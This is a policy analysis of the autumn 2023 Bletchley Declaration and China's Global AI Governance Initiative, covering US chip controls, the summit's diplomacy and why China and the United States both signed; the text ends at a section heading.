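# China, the United States and AI safety diplomacy: the Bletchley Declaration and the Global AI Governance Initiative

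## Two statements on AI in autumn 2023: the background

On 18 October 2023 in Beijing, China's president, Xi Jinping, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of Chinese proposals for how countries should develop and govern artificial intelligence (AI). On 1 November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement about the risks of the most advanced AI systems. They did so at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in England.

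China and the United States were both among the 28, although they were in the middle of a dispute. They are the two leading developers of AI and each other's main rivals in it, and two weeks before the summit the American government had made it harder for Chinese companies to buy the chips that advanced AI runs on.

### From the chip rules to the summit

On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened the export controls it had introduced on 7 October 2022 to restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A company needs a licence to sell a Chinese buyer a chip above a set level of performance, and officials refuse by default. According to *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a press release from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the update added a second threshold, "performance density" (roughly,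 computing power relative to the size of the chip), to catch chips redesigned to fall below the old limit. It also required a licence for sales to any company, wherever it operates, whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, so that Chinese firms could not buy through foreign subsidiaries.

Officials justified the rules mainly on military grounds, arguing that advanced AI can speed up military planning and logistics and help with electronic warfare. The rules largely exempted chips for consumer products. According to Henshall (2023) in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, China's foreign ministry replied that the United States was violating the principles of competition and a market economy.

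Xi announced the Initiative the next day, in his opening speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure and trade programme. In its summary of the speech, China's Ministry of Commerce lists AI under the fifth of Xi's promised steps, on science and technology, along with a plan to raise the number of joint laboratories with partner countries to 100 within five years. Most of those partners are developing countries, so his audience heard about AI governance as part of an offer of development aid and cooperation.

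The Initiative makes more sense as a reply to the whole American policy of chip controls than to the update of 17 October. It objects to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, and the controls were by then a year old. Although it appeared only a day after the update, a text of this kind surely takes longer than that to draft.

On 30 October, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which instructed American government departments on how to manage AI and its risks. The same day, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, welcomed a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI and said in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) that they looked forward to the British summit. The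 United Nations also distributed the Initiative to its members that day, as document A/78/565.

The summit opened on 1 November. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, shared a stage with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology. Her department had issued the new chip rules fifteen days earlier. The British government published the Declaration later that day. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, called it "the first ever international statement about the nature of all those risks" in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

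### What kind of texts they are

The Initiative is one government's proposal. Its main list of points follows the words "we would like to suggest", where "we" means China. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued on the day of the launch, also describes the contents as China's proposals on the development, security and governance of AI.

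On 23 October, China's ambassador asked the Secretary-General to circulate a letter, with the Initiative as an annex, as a document of the General Assembly (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Member states may make such requests, so the UN document number does not mean that the General Assembly endorsed the text, as a vote for a resolution would have. Zhang asked for circulation under five agenda items, ranging from sustainable development to the convention against biological weapons, which suggests how broadly Chinese diplomats defined the subject.

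The Declaration is a joint statement, which means that every government on the list had to be able to live with every sentence. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) the participants resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, and "as appropriate" leaves each government to decide what it will do. (Officials and reporters usually speak of countries "signing" the Declaration. The published text simply lists the countries represented. New Zealand joined a year later.)

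Both texts are non-binding statements of political intent and carry no penalties. Sheehan (2024) notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the Declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and the Associated Press reported in the Daily Herald that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. The G7 code was also voluntary for companies, as the European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) makes clear.

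Of the five texts that governments issued between 17 October and 1 November, only two had legal force, and both were American domestic measures. The three international texts were not binding. Donald Trump rescinded the executive order on the first day of his second term, which NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* records as 20 January 2025. The chip controls rest on a 2018 act of Congress and did not depend on that order.

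The difference in authorship limits how far the Initiative can be compared with the Declaration. Beijing could put whatever it wanted into its own proposal, including complaints about American policy, while the Declaration contains only what 29 parties would accept. A topic may be missing from the Declaration because the parties disagreed about it or because they did not think it belonged there. Nor is the Declaration a purely "Western" document, since China also agreed to it.

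### Frontier AI

The Declaration is mainly about "frontier" AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer questions, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as reading X-rays. The Declaration also includes narrow systems with capabilities that could cause harm, but "frontier AI" now usually refers to general-purpose models.

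This definition is relative, so it shifts as models improve. A model at the frontier in November 2023 is far behind it in December 2026, although the model itself has not changed. The definition therefore does not go out of date when better models appear, but it provides no measure, so two governments can agree to manage the risks of frontier AI and still disagree about whether a particular model counts as frontier AI. For the export controls, by contrast, the Commerce Department sets numerical thresholds, and a seller can calculate whether a chip exceeds them.

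The most advanced AI models in 2023 were also largely American. Baidu's ErnieBot, China's closest equivalent of ChatGPT, still lagged behind it. Jeffrey Ding, a George Washington University specialist on Chinese technology, told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes did better than ErnieBot even when the user wrote in Chinese. He thought this could change soon because Chinese companies were investing heavily.

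### Like-minded countries

Diplomats use "like-minded countries" to mean the United States' allies and partners. The group has no fixed membership, but it does not include China. On the second day of the summit, Sunak announced that "like-minded governments" and AI companies would work together on testing new models before release. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that Chinese representatives took no part in that day's talks and that China was missing from the list of participants. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom.

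Twenty-nine parties had agreed on a description of the risks, and eleven of them joined the arrangement for examining models. Reporters asked Sunak why he had not invited China to the second part. He answered that Britain's policy was to engage with China where possible while protecting itself against risks, and that China had attended and agreed to the Declaration, as he had wanted.

Biden's executive order also distinguished allies from competitors. It committed the administration to developing a framework for AI risks with "international allies and partners", and to promoting safety principles more widely with other nations, "including our competitors". To Beijing, this practice looks like exclusion, and the Initiative explicitly objects to "exclusive groups" that hinder other countries' AI development.

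### Anquan: safety or security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety", where a system does no accidental harm, and "security", or protection from hostile acts and disorder. It appears in the Chinese terms for "national security", "cybersecurity" and "AI safety", according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

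The Chinese version of the Initiative, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), calls on countries to uphold the principle of *fazhan he anquan bingzhong*, equal weight for development and *anquan*. A Chinese reader can take *anquan* here to mean security, safety or both. In the official English, countries should "put equal emphasis on development and security", which will probably make an English reader think of armies, spies and public order. "Development and safety" would make the same reader think of engineers testing a model before its release.

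"Security" is probably the better choice here. The preceding words are about common security among states, and DigiChina describes the balance between security and development as one of Xi's core messages, extending well beyond AI. But when the Communist Party's Central Committee called in July 2024 for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI, the official English version used "safety". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), an annual review from a Beijing-based consultancy, notes that translations of some earlier documents had used "security". Sheehan concludes that the Central Committee meant large-scale threats to the public, because the clause comes after food and drug safety and protection against biological hazards, and the document deals with AI-generated content in a separate section.

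Context does not always make the meaning of *anquan* clear. Sheehan writes that when Chinese regulators first required "*anquan* evaluations" of recommendation algorithms, they aimed to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. The English phrase "safety evaluation" does not convey this aim. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Western researchers who see Chinese and foreign views of safety converging have paid too little attention to the term's political meaning. English terms can change too. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, described the change as a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus.

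### Who acts for each government

- China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents the country's position abroad. Most of the official explanations of the Initiative come from its diplomats.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversees online content, data and public AI services at home, and it also released the text of the Initiative, according to the IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Developers must register public chatbots and image generators with the authorities before launch. Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024.
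- China's Ministry of Science and Technology sent Wu to Bletchley. Its expert committee had already called in 2021 for AI to remain under human control, and Xi's Initiative repeated the idea two years later.
- The White House sets the president's AI policy and publishes readouts, its own summaries of meetings with foreign leaders.
- The US Commerce Department runs the export controls. It has also handled much of the American cooperation on AI safety, and in November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of an international network of government AI safety institutes.
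- The British government called the 2023 summit and decided whom to invite. Sunak asked China to come despite criticism from his predecessor, Liz Truss.

Sheehan also cautions that several parts of the Chinese state compete for leadership on AI governance, so a document from one ministry does not necessarily express the whole leadership's view. A text that Xi announces in person carries more weight.

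### Where matters stand in December 2026

Chinese and American officials are still negotiating about AI. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how that would work. The two presidents disagreed that same week about whether the world needs common rules, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation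 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

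## Why China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration

The Declaration required very little of the governments that signed it, which is the starting point for explaining why both China and the United States did.

Most of the declaration describes risks. It first lists familiar problems with everyday AI, such as bias, loss of privacy and deceptive content. It then describes two further dangers from frontier AI, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means that a system may do things that nobody wanted and that its developers do not know how to prevent. The declaration adds that these risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do. The participants are most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also mention disinformation.

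In the Bletchley Declaration, the participants warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". On 19 October 2023, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported that Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". China and the United States both accepted the word "catastrophic", although the participants did not say how likely the harm was or which models might cause it.

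The Bletchley Declaration says that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which they should meet through safety testing, evaluations and other measures. The participating governments also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, along with more openness from companies, better tools for testing models and more expertise inside government. They acted on the first goal almost immediately. On 2 November, Sunak announced that the participants had agreed to a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, with experts nominated by every country.

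### Two sentences read closely

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, credited British officials with a "major diplomatic breakthrough" (Cuéllar, 2023, *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*). The Associated Press reporters Chan and Lawless (2023), in *Countries at UK summit vow to tackle AI's 'catastrophic' risks*, also considered the signatures an achievement but found the text "light on details". Both judgements are fair, and the lack of detail probably helped secure the signatures. The declaration uses "as appropriate" three times and "where appropriate" twice, and it refers twice to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

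In the declaration's sentence on government policy, the participants agree to focus on "building respective risk-based policies across our countries", where "respective" means that each government writes its own. They will collaborate only "as appropriate", and they recognise that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". A Chinese official could point to the country's existing rules on generative AI, which require AI-generated content to reflect socialist values, as Singer (2024) notes in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*. An American official could point to the executive order on AI that Biden had signed two days earlier. Both governments could therefore claim that they were already meeting this commitment when they agreed to it, even though their policies had very little in common.

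The sentence on transparency is weaker still. In it the participants "encourage", rather than require, "all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency and accountability". They don't name those actors or say who should receive the information, and "context-appropriate" lets each actor decide how much to disclose. The transparency applies to actors' "plans to measure, monitor and mitigate" dangerous capabilities, so a company could publish a plan for testing and keep the results to itself. If a Chinese laboratory discovered that its new model was very good at helping to design pathogens and told only the Chinese government, or an American laboratory did the same with the US government, it would be hard to show that either had gone against the sentence.

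There is a case for the Declaration's loose wording. The 29 parties had very different legal systems, and a firmer text would have needed either fewer signatories or many more months of negotiation. The Declaration also omits chips, military AI and the open release of models, on which Beijing and Washington disagreed. It does include language that each side's partners would like. The participants welcome efforts to protect "human rights and fundamental freedoms" and promise to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

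### How China came to be invited

Sunak first described the summit as open to "like-minded" countries, according to The Independent, and several allies would have preferred to keep it that way. The Japanese government thought it too early to include China in top-level discussions because the G7 had not yet reached a consensus, according to a Nikkei report cited by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Air Street Press, the publication of a London investment firm, cited reports that the European Union and the United States also objected.

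James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, defended the invitation in September as part of a policy of engaging with China where that served the national interest, VOA reported. The timing was awkward because news had just broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. That month, the Guardian reported that Sunak might keep Chinese officials out of half the summit because he feared espionage. Qin An, a Chinese security scholar, told the Global Times that such a decision would reflect a Western tendency to provoke confrontation.

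Beijing was slow to commit to the summit. Oliver Dowden, the British deputy prime minister, confirmed on 26 October that China had accepted its invitation but said he would "wait and see" whether anyone came, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). Four days later, the think tank Chatham House wrote in *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) that China might still withdraw at the last minute, particularly after the new American chip rules.

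Liz Truss, who had been prime minister for a few weeks in 2022, was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation and wrote to Sunak asking him to withdraw it, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. She argued that the Chinese government regarded AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security, and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep to anything agreed at such a meeting. She also reminded Sunak that Dowden himself had ordered Huawei's equipment out of Britain's 5G networks in 2020, as quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* on the trade site Telecoms.com. She thought the same concerns should have decided the guest list.

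Sunak answered his critics on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. His ministers made the same point. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, said the world could not have one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for everyone else, according to City A.M.'s *UK minister*. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, compared AI with climate change, where countries achieve too little by acting alone (NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023)).

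Britain also stood to gain from hosting a Chinese delegation, which would make the summit matter more. Chatham House pointed out that the government wanted to lead on AI governance and that several G7 leaders would not attend.

### Wu's speech and the second day

Wu's remarks at the opening session, where he spoke beside Raimondo, were consistent with the Declaration. He called AI technology "uncertain, unexplainable" and lacking in transparency, as Chan and Lawless reported. He also proposed a system of tests based on levels of risk and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

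Other parts of the speech served Chinese interests more directly. Wu said that countries of any size had "equal rights to develop and use AI," Reuters reported, and he called for AI technologies to be released to the public as open source, so that anyone could download and adapt them. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a military affairs think tank, told Henshall that Wu was alluding to the American chip controls when he spoke of equal rights. Drexel also noted that China benefits from open release, while some people in the West had begun to worry that it would let anyone misuse the most powerful models.

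Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, also called for cooperation among rivals. "Even as nations compete vigorously," she said, they must look for global solutions to global problems, as the superpowers had done in the nuclear age. But she wanted every country to ensure that dangerous AI "technologies do not fall into the wrong hands". This is hard to reconcile with Wu's proposal, since a developer who publishes a model cannot choose who obtains it. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the American company Inflection AI, told reporters that the closed sessions had revealed significant disagreements over open source.

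On the second day, when Sunak chaired the meeting of "like-minded" leaders and companies, Wu appeared in neither the official handshakes nor the group photograph. Initial reports that China took no part that day were wrong. On 3 November the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). A British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries. In The Wire China, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, described a "strange compromise" in which the organisers admitted Wu to the ministerial meeting but kept him out of the later session for like-minded countries.

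It is unclear why Britain did not acknowledge Wu's presence. Dowden had said the day before that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that it "might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters also mentioned protocol, since Wu was junior to the other participants, and a wish to present a united front.

The like-minded session produced the agreement on testing. Ten companies took part: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models built in their countries for risks to national security and public safety, both before and after release. They also planned to share results where they could do so securely, according to the UK government's published statement. These plans are not binding, but they are much more specific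 than anything in the Declaration.

Alibaba and Tencent, the two Chinese companies at the summit, did not join. Triolo reported that both had sent regional managers, while the main American, Canadian and British companies sent chief executives or other senior staff. He thought Baidu, which was invited but did not attend, probably stayed away because Chinese officials had not given it clear guidance. The science ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the testing proposal. China may not have been asked to agree. Dowden's remark suggests that Britain never meant to include China in the testing proposal, and if so, it would be misleading to say that China refused.

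### Why China signed

*China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the official account of the Chinese delegation's aims but no reason for signing. The explanations below are therefore inferences, some much closer to the official record than others.

The best-supported explanation for China's signature is that it wanted to influence future rules. According to Xinhua, the Chinese delegates promoted the Initiative, asked for more representation of developing countries in AI governance, and offered to contribute to "an international mechanism with universal participation". The state-run China Daily had reported before the summit that Wu would present the Initiative there. Five days after the signing, a commentary in China Daily (2023) described the Declaration as similar in spirit to the Initiative, because both refer to using AI "for good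 and for all". A government that wants its own proposals taken seriously has a reason to attend, and it needs to sign to be a member in good standing. Participants in a workshop at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had similarly argued beforehand that China would engage more readily with a framework it had helped to create, according to Air Street Press.

However, nobody made rules at Bletchley, and Britain closed the session that came nearest to doing so. China sent a vice-minister. If Xi's government had expected the summit to shape AI regulation, it would probably have sent someone more senior and told the heads of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to go. It seems more likely that China was interested in later meetings, which might matter more.

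Chinese leaders may also have been worried about AI itself. On 26 October, several Chinese academics joined Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other Western colleagues, with Bengio and Hinton listed first, in a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. One of the Chinese academics was Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and one of China's most famous computer scientists. The website of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, also lists Yao as a signatory of the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice.

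It is less certain that the Chinese government shares Yao's fears. Drexel told Henshall that the authorities do not usually welcome petitions, so he would not be surprised if the scientists had cleared the paper with officials first. Official approval could mean that the government shared their fears. Drexel said it could also mean that talking about safety was useful to Beijing in other ways, if only by buying time for China's own AI development. Triolo wrote in the same month that the debate about losing control of AI had been "much less of a focus in China", where the government and companies were more interested in the benefits of using advanced models.

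Singer, a Carnegie researcher on Chinese AI policy, makes the best case that Chinese leaders' concern about AI safety is genuine. He notes that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi have called for measures to prevent a loss of human control, and that the party leadership has linked AI safety to national security. But he was writing in October 2024, and he says the concern had grown since Bletchley. His evidence therefore better explains why Chinese leaders later praised the summit than why they signed in November 2023. Wu's remarks about human control are the main official evidence from the time, but they are limited evidence of motive because ministers commonly say such things at safety summits.

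A third explanation, that China offered cooperation on safety in the hope of easing the chip controls, is weak in its simplest form. Wu's remark about equal rights shows that the controls were on the delegation's mind. But China signed without getting anything in return, and a government that wants leverage would more naturally withhold its signature. The United States was not offering a bargain either. On 3 October, Raimondo had said that the United States would be "a little bit crazy" to let China use American AI technology for its military, according to Fortune (2023). Two months later, she said in a radio interview carried by KBIA (2023) that there was "no room for negotiation" on the matter.

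In a more subtle version, Drexel suggested that Chinese leaders might push for strict international safety rules to slow American companies down if they came to believe that the controls made it impossible to keep pace. He presented this as speculation about a future choice, and the Declaration would have been an odd way to pursue that aim, since it slows nobody down. It is more plausible that the summit gave Beijing a respectable platform for complaining about the controls.

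The remaining explanation is that signing committed China to very little. China did not have to change a law, open a laboratory or admit an inspector, and the text allowed for its "national circumstances". Anyone can check this against the wording, without confirmation from Chinese officials. However, the light commitments do not explain why China attended at all, and attending had drawbacks. China accepted a description of AI risk that Britain had promoted, went to a summit whose hosts kept its minister out of sight on the second day, and did so two weeks after the United States had tightened the chip controls. It could easily have justified staying away. China probably came mainly because it hoped for influence, and partly because it was worried about AI. The weak wording then made signing easy.

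### Why the United States signed

The official American reasoning is easier to find, but it does not fully explain why the United States signed. Raimondo argued that AI safety requires coordination among all countries, including "the commitment of every country to prevent misuse". This suggests that Washington may have signed to draw China into a shared account of the risks. If Chinese officials had publicly agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, American officials could later raise the subject without first having to argue that the risk existed. Richard Ghiasy of Leiden University told Sim, in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, that AI was "low-hanging fruit" for the meeting between Biden and Xi that observers expected later that month.

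Yet Raimondo did not mention China in her prepared remarks, and the argument for including China came mainly from British ministers. If the United States objected to the invitation, as reports cited by Air Street Press claimed, then drawing China in cannot have been America's reason for supporting the summit, though it may have become a reason for signing the declaration. Once Wu was on his way, the Americans had to choose between a statement with China's name on it and a public quarrel at a British event. Biden's executive order also gives some support to the idea that they signed partly to draw China in, since it included a promise to promote safety principles to competitors as well as allies.

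Loyalty to Britain is a simpler explanation for the American signature. Sunak had staked a good deal on the summit, and Washington sent both Raimondo and Vice-President Kamala Harris. In her speech, Raimondo welcomed Britain's new AI Safety Institute, announced an American one, and promised a formal partnership between the two. An American refusal to sign would have wrecked a close ally's main achievement at the summit. The White House very likely took this into account, though this is inferred from the circumstances.

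The Americans supported the British summit while making clear that they thought the United States should lead. On the first day, Harris gave a separate speech at the American embassy in London, urging governments to address "the full spectrum" of AI risks. Chan and Lawless report that she gave the examples of a faulty algorithm that causes an elderly patient to lose his health care plan and an abusive partner who threatens a woman with fake photographs. These harms were already happening, whereas Sunak had built the summit around future ones. Harris also presented Biden's executive order as proof that the United States was leading by example.

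The United States also had little to lose by signing. The order already told the Commerce Department to ask frontier developers about their safety measures and their red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. That went further than the Declaration, which encouraged "context-appropriate transparency". Washington could cooperate abroad without China through the G7 code, the partnership with the British institute and the testing agreement, and it had the export controls for dealing with China itself. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Henshall that many people in the American government hoped export restrictions would be enough, and that there were "real reasons to question that".

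This last explanation fits the sequence of events best, though it is still an analyst's interpretation. Its weakness is that the allied commitments were also voluntary, so they differed from the Declaration in detail and trust rather than legal force. But unlike the other two, it explains how the United States could sign a statement on shared risks with China in the same fortnight as it cut China off from more chips. The Declaration did not affect chip policy, and the work American officials cared about most was taking place in meetings that Wu could not attend.

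### Was it a mistake to invite China?

Before the summit, Air Street Press made the fullest case against inviting China. It argued that China's domestic rules serve political control more than safety. It also cited work by Drexel and Hannah Kelley on "disaster amnesia", their term for the Chinese authorities' habit of suppressing bad news, as in the four-month cover-up of the SARS outbreak in 2002. If the authorities did the same with AI, other governments would learn of a serious accident late or never.

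Another argument against including China was its conduct in international bodies. According to Air Street Press, Chinese representatives made company delegates at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms standards, take their phones into the voting booth to prove that they had voted "correctly". China also tried to move internet standards into that agency, where only governments can negotiate. The democracies had also not yet agreed among themselves on what they wanted to govern, so bringing in "a motivated adversary with a clear philosophy" at that stage seemed reckless.

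Drexel was doubtful about what would follow. He told Henshall that the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China in AI, and that anyone who saw the two countries coming together at Bletchley was missing the larger picture. He said American diplomats often complain that they try to treat issues of common concern, such as climate change, space debris and biological risks, separately, but China uses them in its wider contest with the United States. Drexel described this as the American perception. Chinese diplomats could reply that the United States mixed technology and rivalry first, through its chip controls.

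Jeffrey Ding replied to the sceptics that China is one of the two main developers of frontier models, so a discussion of the risks of those models without China would leave out a large part of the subject. A commentary in the South China Morning Post conceded that Truss might well be right about Chinese compliance, but argued that Britain was still right to try to build a consensus. Singer agreed a year later, calling the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

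Truss's concern about compliance matters little for the Declaration, which contains few commitments a government could break, but it would matter greatly for a treaty. The Declaration also shows little sign of the authoritarian influence that Air Street Press feared, since the participants refer to human rights three times and never mention state control of the internet. The objection that democracies should first agree among themselves was sound, and Sunak in effect accepted it when he limited the testing agreement to like-minded countries, which he could do without excluding China from the whole summit.

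In his reply to Drexel, Trager addresses whether rivals can cooperate at all. He cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though, as he pointed out to Henshall, they were hardly on good terms at the time. Two governments can share a narrow goal for selfish reasons without trusting each other about anything else.

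The example works well for terrorism, since neither China nor the United States wants a small group to build a biological weapon with the help of an AI model, as Singer also argues. It works less well as a model for the Declaration, which has no binding obligations or inspections, whereas the treaty is binding and international inspectors check civilian nuclear material. A more serious difference is that the two superpowers of 1968 both wanted to keep a dangerous technology in few hands. At Bletchley, Raimondo wanted that for dangerous AI, while Wu asked for AI technologies to be open to everyone. A non-proliferation agreement for AI would require one side to give way.

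## What the Global AI Governance Initiative says and how Beijing argues for it

Wu Zhaohui was repeating a line from the Initiative when he told the Bletchley summit that countries of any size had equal rights to develop and use AI. The Initiative runs to about a thousand words in English and contains eleven proposals. Hardly any government would object to most of them, but the United States could not accept the ones on access to technology without giving up its chip policy.

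### Where the text came from

Paul Triolo wrote in The Wire China that the CAC and the Ministry of Science and Technology drafted the Initiative. The text reflects both the regulator's concerns, in its warnings about disinformation and stolen data, and the science ministry's interest in promoting technology, in its calls for open access and technological cooperation.

Some of the Initiative's ideas were older. *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, by Sihao Huang, notes that a paper on AI ethics submitted by the Chinese foreign ministry in Geneva in November 2022 already called for regulation to suit "national conditions" and condemned the malicious obstruction of other countries' technology. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony,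 according to *Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). Chinese diplomats were therefore complaining about exclusive groups months before the chip rules of 17 October.

The original Chinese text, which appears alongside essays by Chinese scholars in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案 [Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance]* (2024), is blunter than the official English. In Chinese, the drafters oppose "maliciously" obstructing other countries' AI development, but the translators left that word out. The Chinese clause on disinformation is about countries that exploit their technological *advantage* in AI, whereas the English has only "using AI technologies". The translators also dropped the duty of a company that supplies AI to another country to accept the jurisdiction of that country's law, in addition to obeying it.

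China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented the Initiative as part of Xi's wider diplomacy, alongside his Global Development Initiative, Global Security Initiative and Global Civilization Initiative. Xi began this series of proposals in 2021 and added a Global Governance Initiative in September 2025 (Khodachek and Leksyutina, 2026, *Conflicting views*). In *Decoding China's Global Governance Initiatives*, a study of the programme from a Southeast Asian perspective, Singh and Hoang (2025) see the first three as a joint attempt to "reorient the axes of global governance". The AI text repeats the themes of all three, referring to sustainable development, "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" and the progress of human civilization. Several of its clauses are general enough to apply to the internet or satellites with little rewriting.

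AI also offered China an unusually good opportunity to shape international norms, because most of the rules for it did not exist yet. *Shaping AI's Future?*, an academic article that predates the Initiative, describes a Chinese ambition to move from following such norms to shaping them. That is hard to do in economic governance, where the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have had their rules for decades.

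### The eleven proposals

The official English version, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has no headings. The ministry's spokesperson never sorted the individual proposals into development, security and governance, and several would fit more than one category.

On development, the Global AI Governance Initiative begins with the principle that AI should be "people-centered". It says AI should increase human wellbeing and help with problems such as climate change, on condition that it respects people's rights and interests and ensures "social security". The Chinese term, *shehui anquan*, refers to the safety or security of society, which in Chinese politics includes public order, and not to pensions.

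The most contentious proposal, which also concerns development, is that every country should have the same right to build and use AI, whatever its size, power or "social system". Diplomats use "social system" to distinguish, say, a one-party communist state from a liberal democracy, so the clause rules out withholding AI from a country because of how it is governed. The Global AI Governance Initiative also asks countries to share knowledge and release AI technologies as open source. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct others, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". A unilateral coercive measure is economic pressure that one state applies on its own authority, such as the American chip controls, although the text names no country.

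An equal right to develop AI could mean that no government may stop another from building AI with its own engineers and factories. It could also have a stronger meaning, that countries with advanced chips must go on selling them. The stronger meaning is the one that matters to China, and the Initiative comes close to it by objecting to the disruption of supply chains.

The security proposals start by saying that suppliers of AI products should respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and "strictly abide by their laws". They also say that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". Huang thought this resembled the fears of losing control that Chinese policymakers had expressed after the release of ChatGPT. Other clauses call for joint action against terrorists and criminal gangs who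 misuse AI, for prudence in military uses, and for the protection of personal data.

The Global AI Governance Initiative also calls for a testing system "based on AI risk levels", in which officials would treat dangerous systems more strictly than harmless ones and revise their methods quickly as the technology changed. It says developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". But it does not define the risk levels, give an example of a high-risk system or specify who would do the testing.

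On governance, the Global AI Governance Initiative calls for non-discrimination, ethical review and the use of AI to manage AI risks. It calls for international rules to develop gradually, by consensus, and "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". It also calls for developing countries to have more "representation and voice" and to receive practical help. As for a new international body to govern AI, China supports only holding talks at the United Nations about creating one, and the Initiative does not specify what powers it would have.

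Deciding by consensus fits awkwardly with the Initiative's emphasis on equality. It would give every small country a veto on paper, but it would also let China or the United States block a proposal that most developing countries support.

### Beijing's argument

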